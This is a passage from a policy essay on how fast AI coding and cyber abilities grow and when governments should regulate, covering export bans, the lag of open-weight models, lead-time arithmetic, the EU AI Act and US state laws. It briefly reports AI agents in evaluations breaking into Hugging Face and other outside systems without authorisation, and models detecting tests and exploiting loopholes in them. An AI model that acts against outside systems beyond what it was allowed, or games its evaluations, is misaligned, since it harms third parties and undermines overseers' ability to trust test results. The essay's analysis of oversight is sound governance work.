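| 26 February 2027 | UK consultation closes | 46 |

The US ban came three days after the models' release. It covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those on Anthropic's staff, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic objected that the reported bypass had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. About two weeks later, the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). When the ban ended, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future models before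 release.

The government could act this quickly because it used existing export control powers. But the ban cut off defenders along with potential attackers.

Financial authorities moved more slowly. The European Systemic Risk Board and the Bank of England had issued warnings by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, called cyber risk from advanced AI the "most immediate concern".

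The UK's November proposals would explain how existing requirements apply to cyberattacks, without adding new rules. The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026) reports that firms would have to be able to rebuild critical systems without relying on backups that attackers might have tampered with. It also notes that UK financial firms reported 38 cyber incidents in October, the second-highest monthly total in five years. That total does not show how many involved AI.

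Some banks acted before receiving guidance. The Dutch bank ING now switches systems off at the first sign of trouble, its chief technology officer said in December (PYMNTS, *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks*, 2026). He considers a few hours without a service less harmful than a possible break-in. ING also separates its systems from one another to make attacks more expensive, even though this can delay new features.

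OpenAI's models went from the company's "High" level of cyber risk to "Critical", the top of its scale, in about seven months. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" as a precaution. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said on 7 August that the company could not rule out "Critical" for Astra. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it announced that the model met that level (Goryachev, 2026). These are OpenAI's own judgements, although Irregular's results also show a large jump.

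In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Martin reports that models in evaluations at Anthropic, Meta and AISI also took unauthorised action against outside systems. Vetting customers does not prevent such incidents, because they happen while developers and evaluators are testing the models.

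### How much time restricted access buys

Mythos Preview runs only on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so Anthropic can refuse customers, monitor use and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and nobody can recall the copies.

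In July 2026 AISI compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short cyber tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gives more weight to the four-month estimate because it has far more short tasks than simulated networks.

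The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The table compares results on "The Last Ones" from AISI and from a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI (2026).

| Model | Attempts that finished | Average steps out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 22 |
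| GLM-5.2, open-weight (June) | – | 11 |
| Kimi K3, open-weight (July) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best US models tested by July | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the simulation just over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But its average of 17 steps is closer to Opus 4.6's, which suggests a lag of about five months. Kimi K3 was much further behind on a harder test with 41 flaws from the Chrome browser. It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

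A lag of four to seven months after April 2026 would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. By late November, it had listed no newer comparison. In June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have such models within six to 12 months.

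Defenders can't use all of that time. The second group of organisations waited eight weeks for access to Mythos Preview. If one of them then took six weeks to find and repair its worst flaws, and its customers took four weeks to install the repairs, 18 weeks would have passed. That would use up all of a four-month lag and leave about 12 weeks of a seven-month one. Giving more defenders access sooner would help but would also increase the chance that somebody misuses or steals the model.

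The lag is also short compared with the time regulators take. The UK consultation closes almost 11 months after Anthropic's announcement, longer than the largest lag AISI measured in 2025. To have new protections in place before an open-weight equivalent appears, regulators would have to start work before the closed model is announced, or rely on powers they already have.

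## Regulating early or waiting for evidence

Claude Mythos Preview appeared long before UK regulators had guidance ready. The general argument for regulating AI early runs as follows:

1. AI's coding ability is growing fast.
2. At some level, that ability makes grave harm possible.
3. Rules take a long time to prepare.
4. Harm that happens before the rules take effect would be very costly or impossible to reverse.
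5. Governments must therefore start preparing before the evidence is complete.

There is good but limited evidence of fast growth. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023 on software tasks that a computer can grade, and OpenAI's record of its own research tasks implies a doubling about every five months at 50% success. At 80% success, the same record shows hardly any growth. The case for regulating early is therefore stronger for people worried about attackers, who can do damage even if they often fail, than for people worried about AI replacing reliable employees.

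A time horizon does not show that grave harm is possible. AISI's simulated company network comes closer to showing this because it tests the harmful act itself, but it had no active defenders. Whether a new ability favours attackers also depends on the practical barriers to using it, as Sarma and colleagues point out. For recursive self-improvement, METR has measured faster progress at one company. Whether that leads to catastrophe depends on how future systems would behave, which no coding test can determine.

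Coding tests also don't measure how long it takes to put rules in place, which depends on the powers a government already has. The US government barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, but a major new law can take years. Governments also have to recruit scarce experts and set up secure testing, which takes years, as Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance.

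Some harms are harder to reverse than others. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A company can usually repair a faulty program, and a government can help programmers who have lost their jobs, although earlier help is better.

Even if all four premises are true, they support only preparation. Justifying a particular rule also requires showing that the rule, written with today's knowledge, would do more good than harm. The strongest objections to early regulation are about this missing step, and better measurements of AI coding would not resolve them.

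### Counting back from a forecast

If a rule takes *L* months to put in place and a dangerous ability will arrive on date *F*, the government must start by *F* − *L*. But a forecast gives a range of possible dates, so someone has to choose which one to use as *F*. Choosing the median means accepting a 50% chance that the ability arrives before the rule.

The choice should depend on the risk a government is willing to accept. If that risk is *p*, the latest starting date is

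*F*ₚ − *L*

where *F*ₚ is the date by which the forecast gives a probability *p* that the ability has arrived.

The fast forecast here is the AI Futures Project's from November 2026, in which a superhuman AI researcher probably arrives in 2027. The slow one is the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The table assumes that the chance of arrival is the same each month from December 2026 onwards, and that the cumulative chance reaches 50% at the end of 2027 in the fast forecast and in mid-2047 in the slow one. The wait until the cumulative chance reaches *p* is then the median wait multiplied by log₂(1/(1 − *p*)). At 10%, for example, the slow forecast gives 247 × 0.152, or about 37 months, which is January 2030. A rule that takes 24 months must therefore start by January 2028.

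| Accepted risk that the ability arrives first | Latest start, fast forecast | Latest start, slow forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | December 2024 | June 2026 |
| 10% | January 2025 | January 2028 |
| 25% | May 2025 | June 2033 |
| 50% | December 2025 | mid-2045 |

Under the slow forecast, a government that wanted a 5% risk of finishing too late, rather than 50%, would have to start 19 years earlier, on a date that has already passed. Even a government that expects human-level AI in the 2040s could therefore be late. Under the fast forecast, the start date has already passed at every level of risk in the table. A government that started a 24-month process in December 2026 would have a 72% chance of finishing too late under the fast forecast and a 7% chance under the slow one. If it gave the fast forecast only a one-in-five chance of being right, its overall risk would still be about 20%.

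These dates depend heavily on the assumption that the monthly chance is constant. A forecaster who was sure that nothing would happen before 2035 could wait until 2033 at any level of accepted risk. Governments should therefore ask forecasters for the date by which they see a 5% or 10% chance, because that date is hard to infer from the median. The two forecasts also concern different events, and outperforming people at every task is the harder of the two.

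The acceptable risk depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If an unneeded rule costs $1 billion and the lack of a needed one costs $20 billion, a rule is worth having once the risk exceeds about 5%. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because setting up an evaluation team too early does far less harm than being unprepared for a dangerous ability. They also warn that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution if someone imagines a large enough catastrophe.

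*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects such calculations altogether. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but no comparable record or precise model exists for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to treat 5% as a precise threshold, but the lead-time condition can still rule out some plans. If the fast forecast is even plausible, a law that takes 24 months can't be a country's only protection.

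### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge described a more general form of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society does not know what harm it will do, so "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as he wrote in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, adds that interest groups form around the technology and obstruct later controls.

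Coding agents are already becoming harder to control in this way. METR struggled to repeat its trial because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. The company that set out to double its output handed most of its code review to AI. In 2024, that company could easily have followed a rule that a person must review every change. To follow it now, the company would have to find many more reviewers or merge less code.

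The evidence dilemma in the *International AI Safety Report* resembles Collingridge's, but he worried that society would lose control of a technology, whereas Bengio and colleagues worry that people will suffer serious harm while governments wait for proof. Collingridge also assumed that knowledge improves with time, but they report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Waiting may therefore produce more test results without making them more reliable.

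Collingridge's remedies for the dilemma included keeping several technical options open and making decisions that are easy to correct, rather than trying to predict better. Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite the dilemma often neglect these remedies. For coding agents, lawmakers could write a rule that expires after two years unless they renew it, or a hospital could make sure it can replace its AI supplier.

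Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" applies a similar idea to governments. They would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They think the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is worth the money. They underestimate the loss to other projects, because experts who understand advanced AI are scarce, and a government that hires them for one project can't use them on another. Their distinction between regulating and preparing to regulate is still useful, because a government can build a testing laboratory without deciding in advance which models it will restrict.

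### Why waiting can be the better choice

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, even if the models improve quickly. Companies have to turn new techniques into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If AI in general spreads this slowly, governments will have years to watch its effects and write rules based on them.

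Programmers have adopted AI faster than this account suggests. Most developers were already using AI tools in 2025, and some companies have since reorganised their work around them. But the wider economy has so far fitted the account well. Developers are writing far more code without gaining more users, and there is no clear effect on GDP or total employment. For rules on jobs, slow adoption is a good reason to wait for evidence first. Sarma and colleagues also favour responding to observed effects on jobs and wages, but they warn that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to build. A government that starts building them only after mass layoffs will not have them ready in time.

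The slow-adoption argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, accepts this. Its two authors expect defenders to cope because older bug-finding programs, which work at a scale no human can match, became standard defensive tools. But they also say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and they want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing there and to reward experts who report flaws. Slow adoption makes this more urgent, since a hospital that takes years to adopt new software may take years to adopt new defences too.

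Early rules can also target the wrong thing. Winter and Bullock's example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months of the governor's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes the cost of earlier experiments, but a legislature would still have needed a new bill to lower the threshold. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to applying labels such as "high-risk" to whole fields like insurance, because an insurer may use AI to reject a claim or just to read the text on a scanned form.

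Regulating early harms competition and innovation, but the harm is hard to measure. According to Sarma and colleagues, the cost of complying with rules favours large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Narayanan and Kapoor add that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would leave many products dependent on the same model, so one flaw could affect them all. US restrictions on encryption software are a precedent. The government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their messages, but it later made online banking possible. The mistake was reversible, but courts and officials were slow to remove the restrictions.

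Waiting has value even when a rule looks worthwhile today. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and has a 40% chance of being needed, in which case it prevents $40 billion of harm. Imposing it now is worth 0.4 × 40 − 10, or $6 billion on average. If a year of research would show whether the rule is needed, the government could wait and impose it only if it is. Waiting is worth 0.4 × (40 − 10), or $12 billion on average, minus 40% of the harm that a real danger would cause during the year. Waiting is therefore better if that harm would be less than $15 billion.

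The answer changes if officials can repeal the rule after a year at a total cost of only $2 billion. Imposing it now is then worth 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 2, or $10.8 billion, and waiting is better only if a real danger would do less than $3 billion of harm during that year. In both cases, waiting helps only if the research gets done, because otherwise the government would face the same uncertainty a year later.

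### Evidence that nobody has to collect

That condition is the basis of the best argument against waiting. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to reveal, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's report, and lawyers advise them not to put dangers in writing because a court might later see the documents.

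Casper and colleagues also point out that a good record can mislead people about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings. The quiet weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 could mislead people in the same way.

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They criticise a 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which said that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They say that five of its 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. Casper and colleagues also accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to delay some rules.

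Those rules govern what companies may do with AI. Rules on how companies work, such as a duty to test models and report the results, produce knowledge. Food law has both types. A government needs to know that an ingredient is harmful before banning it, but a nutrition label is most useful when people do not yet know what is in the food. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registers of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 the UK and the US each had only one of the 15 fully in place, a government AI institute.

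The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a register, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no clear role. Narayanan and Kapoor support "evidence-seeking policies" too, including transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. Both sides can therefore accept reporting duties without first agreeing on how fast AI will improve or how dangerous it will be.

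People with opposite aims call for evidence-based policy, so such calls do not settle the remaining dispute. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that two US administrations with sharply different views on regulation both told federal agencies to base policy on evidence. The important question is what to do while the evidence is weak, and the answer should depend on how much a measure costs and how easily a government can undo it.

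### From reporting duties to halts

The growth rate determines how long a government can wait before choosing the more expensive measures. Suppose the best models in September 2026 could complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and lawmakers want a rule in place before models can complete tasks that take a work-year, or 2,000 hours. Task length would have to double about 5.6 times to reach that point. The work-year is only an example, since nobody has shown that grave harm begins there.

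| Doubling time | Models reach a work-year | A 24-month rule must start by | Growth during 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | February 2028 | February 2026 | 256 times |
| 7 months | end of 2029 | end of 2027 | 11 times |
| 14 months | April 2033 | April 2031 | 3 times |

These dates are median estimates, so a government that accepts less than a 50% risk of acting too late should start earlier. The next table lists measures in order, starting with the cheapest and easiest to undo and ending with the most expensive.

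| Measure | Cost, and how easy it is to undo | If doubling takes 3 months | If it takes 7 months | If it takes 14 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting duties | Low; easy to repeal | Start now | Start now | Start now |
| Audits | Moderate; easy to repeal | Every 3 months | Every 7 months | About once a year |
| Security rules | Higher; companies can't recover the money | Use existing powers now | Draft now | Start with the most capable models |
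| Licences | High; hard to remove once companies depend on them | Too late for an ordinary 24-month law | Decide by the end of 2027 | Gather evidence until about 2030 |
| Halts | Very high; quick to lift, but lost work remains lost | Prepare emergency procedures now | Prepare procedures | Little case based on speed |

However fast AI code generation improves, reporting duties come first. Winter and Bullock describe a proposed US rule that would have required about five companies to each email the government roughly once every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. Such duties need careful wording, however. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that, if regulators interpret the EU's duty too narrowly, incidents like the OpenAI agents' break-in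 at Hugging Face could go unreported.

Audits are more burdensome because outsiders need access to trade secrets, and their findings go out of date. Between annual audits, the time horizon grows 16-fold if it doubles every three months, but less than twofold if it doubles every 14 months. The table therefore sets the interval between audits to one doubling time, so that the horizon grows only twofold between them. METR used about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks at Anthropic. If each audit took as much work, auditing six companies four times a year would need about 14 full-time auditors. That is affordable, but a government would struggle to find and train them after an emergency had begun.

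Security rules, such as requirements to protect a model's weights from theft, depend less on the doubling time than the other entries in the table do. Mythos Preview already exists, so there would be reason to protect it even if growth slowed. A company can't recover its spending on secure computers if the danger turns out to be small, but it can't recover stolen weights either. Slower growth would mainly give regulators time to exempt weaker models and smaller companies.

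Licences require much stronger evidence, because they would let the government decide who may build or release a model, and companies that already have licences would have an interest in keeping competitors out. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that criminals can ignore licensing rules. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) finds that the US Constitution significantly limits the government's power to license models, so lawsuits could also delay licensing there. If the doubling time is 14 months, a government could collect about four more years of evidence before deciding. If it is three months, the government would have to rely on existing powers or on a law it had prepared in advance, to take effect only when models reached a certain level.

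The effect of a halt depends more on the speed of progress than the effect of any other measure does. If everyone stopped development for six months, that would prevent a fourfold increase in the time horizon if it doubles every three months, but only a 1.3-fold increase if it doubles every 14 months. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, so a six-month halt that applied only to the leading companies could let the others nearly catch up.

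Narayanan and Kapoor say an intervention needs a stronger justification if it acts on expected harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency halt could do all three. Lawmakers can avoid bypassing the normal process with little effort by deciding in advance who may order a halt, what evidence is required and when the halt must end.

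## How long AI laws take in the EU and the US

The examples above use 24 months as the time it takes to put a rule in place. The EU's AI Act took 39 months to become law, and some of its duties will not apply until 2028. A California legislator introduced a much narrower bill in January 2025, and companies had to comply with it a year later.

### The AI Act's timetable

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. National governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, then had to agree on a text with the European Parliament. The Council's *Timeline* shows that the Council adopted its position in December 2022 and reached a deal with Parliament a year later, after three days of talks.

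The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), phased in most of its duties over the three years after it became law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2022 | Council agrees its position | 20 |
| December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a deal | 32 |
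| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside products apply (originally August 2027) | 87 |

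General-purpose models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, can do many kinds of task. High-risk systems are those used where mistakes could seriously harm people, for example to rank job applicants or as a safety component in a lift.

Companies that develop general-purpose models had legal duties for a year before anyone could enforce them. The Commission could not investigate a company, order changes or impose a fine until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). During that year, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about three hours to at least 16 hours, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

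The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Quarterly audits of six companies would take about 14 auditors, leaving about 22 staff for the unit's other work.

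### General-purpose models entered halfway through

The 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended use. Language models don't fit this scheme, because the same model can write a poem, screen job applications and find security flaws. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council agreed its position. That position already included a short section on general-purpose systems but left the detailed duties for later. Parliament's version of June 2023 added duties for foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that the companies developing these models should regulate themselves, but the final deal kept binding rules.

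Algolia's *Article 52a* reproduces a draft in which the rules on the most powerful models are Article 52a. Drafters add a letter to an article number to insert an article without renumbering the rest. The rules became Article 51 in the final Act.

A faster procedure would have made the EU's AI Act worse in one respect. If the EU had passed the 2021 proposal within 18 months, before ChatGPT appeared, the Act would have had no rules designed for the models behind today's coding agents.

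The rules that made it into the Act have held up fairly well. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that the Act was designed to handle rapid technical change because it assesses general-purpose models by their abilities and potential impact. The commentary also notes that the Act mentions offensive cyber abilities, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Negotiators agreed on the Act 28 months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

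### Counting doublings while lawmakers work

Dividing the length of a delay by a doubling time gives the number of times the time horizon would double while lawmakers work or companies wait.

| Interval | Length | Doublings at 7 months each | Doublings at 3.6 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 5.6 | – |
| Duties for general-purpose models without enforcement | 12 months | 1.7 | 3.3 |
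| Postponement for stand-alone high-risk systems | 16 months | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Passing the law that postponed them | 8 months | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The first row has no figure for the faster rate because METR found growth that fast only among recent models. At seven months per doubling, the horizon grows nearly 50-fold in 39 months. During the 16-month postponement, it would grow about fivefold at the slower rate and 22-fold at the faster one.

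These figures only restate each delay as a number of doublings, and they don't show that a rule has become useless. The number of doublings is informative only for rules whose value depends on what models can do. A requirement to keep records of how a system rejected job applicants, for example, makes as much sense for a model with a 40-hour horizon as for one with a four-minute horizon.

The high-risk duties mostly do not apply to AI coding. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* lists the eight areas in which the use of a stand-alone system can make it high-risk, including employment, education and law enforcement. Writing software is not one of them, although an agent that helped run a power grid might fall under critical infrastructure. The postponement left in place the duties for the models behind coding agents, so its 4.4 doublings are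 not evidence that Europe has left AI coding unregulated for that long.

The year without enforcement is more worrying because the duties for the most powerful models are meant to limit risks such as cyberattacks, which depend on how capable the models are.

### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The recitals of the postponing law, the numbered paragraphs that precede the rules, give two reasons for the delay: the technical standards that would have shown companies how to comply were late, and national governments were late in setting up authorities. Neither reason concerns how fast AI was improving. The Commission also missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and according to National Law Review, national authorities struggled to appoint enforcers.

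A lead time (*L*) that ends when a law enters into force is too short. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (November 2025), a think-tank report, described the EU as still busy setting up institutions and writing secondary rules 15 months after the Act entered into force. A government that counts back from a forecast should include the time for this work in *L*, or write a rule simple enough to need little of it.

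The EU postponed its AI rules much faster than it made them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission proposed the amending law on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Companies therefore had to prepare for the original deadline even though it might be postponed at the last moment.

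The delay may also create permanent exceptions. A company that sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This helps companies with stable products more than companies that redesign their AI systems every few months.

The same law added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. For this ban, the recitals do cite "technological and societal developments" since the original Act. Agence Europe links the ban to a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The EU can act quickly when the harm is already visible and few people defend the practice. The Council and Parliament added the ban during negotiations, so it took at most eight months from first draft to law.

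### A compute threshold that ages

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

Training compute has a practical advantage over ability as a measure, because a company can estimate it before training ends. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that companies must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or becoming aware of it. They can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's abilities do not pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

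The disadvantage is that better methods let companies reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a tenfold drop takes

1 / log₁₀ *r* years

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, which matches the efficiency gain of about 200% a year mentioned earlier, it will fall tenfold in 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold a year, this will take 1.3 years. A company could then use 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold, to build a model as capable as one that used to take 10^25 FLOP.

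Almost 32 months passed between the political deal and the start of enforcement. In that time, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability would fall about 18-fold at the slower rate and 115-fold at the faster one.

But companies also spend more on training, so more models exceed the threshold each year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) said that tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months. The threshold can therefore exclude an efficient new model while including many older designs no longer near the frontier.

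The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls the compute threshold "initial" and says that it should change with algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because dangerous abilities then take less compute, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only a few leading companies. I would lower it for cyberattacks, since an ability to break into hospitals is no less dangerous when 50 models have it. For abilities that nobody has seen before, it makes more sense to raise it and concentrate on the newest models.

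The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a decision that supplements or amends a law without a new legislative procedure. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and can extend that to six. At 3.6 months per doubling, six months is 1.7 doublings, compared with 5.6 for the original Act at the slower rate. Pinsent Masons describes updating the threshold as a duty when a change is necessary, but someone still has to decide whether a change is necessary. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Frequent changes would make it harder for companies to know which rules will apply to a model they are planning.

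Even if the threshold is outdated, the Commission can designate an efficient model below it as a systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the model's size and the quality of its training data. Companies must notify the Commission of models above the threshold, but the Commission's small staff must find those below it and make a case for designating them.

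The recital has another weakness that changing the number would not fix. It counts computing used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and creating artificial training data, but a model can also do more when users let it compute for longer, as AISI's cyber tests with a higher token limit showed.

### Shorter laws in American states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover far less than the AI Act. Both require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

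| Law | Introduced | Signed | Takes effect | Months from introduction to effect | Doublings at 7 and 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 1.7 and 3.3 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 3.1 and 6.1 |

The 12 months for SB 53 don't include most of 2024, which its sponsor spent on SB 1047, an earlier bill that was vetoed. California took 23 months counting from the introduction of SB 1047.

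SB 53 needs few technical standards because each company writes its own safety plan and reviews it at least once a year. A company can start testing for a new ability without waiting for the legislature, but it can also choose weak tests. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. From 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to that definition every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. At seven months per doubling, 2030 was more than seven doublings after the governor signed the law.

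California's SB 813, introduced in February 2025, proposed a more flexible method, in which the state would approve private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. The organisations could revise their tests every few months, but they might compete for customers by making the tests easy.

Colorado's experience with a broader law on how companies use AI resembles the EU's. The governor signed the law in 2024, but the legislature replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the replacement as based mainly on notices and quotes the privacy group EPIC's complaint that it drops important safety and testing requirements. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that rules on many uses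 of AI are more likely to be delayed than disclosure duties for a few developers.

Even a narrow bill can fail quickly. Utah's HB 286 used the same 10^26 threshold as California and would have required safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House called it "unfixable", and it failed in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to try again next session, a delay of about a year, or 3.3 doublings at the faster rate.

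### A voluntary accord in Washington

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026. Instead, President Trump and six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

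On 3 December US officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The controls are partly meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

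The accord takes four months to go from signature to working controls, which is about one doubling even at the faster rate, so it is quicker than any of the laws above. However, its commitments are not legally binding, so the government cannot fine a company that misses a date. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported at the time of signing that the White House was considering making them binding.

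Bengio and colleagues noted in February that most efforts to manage AI risks were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements. The US federal government has mostly tried to stop the states from passing such laws.

### Attempts to override state laws

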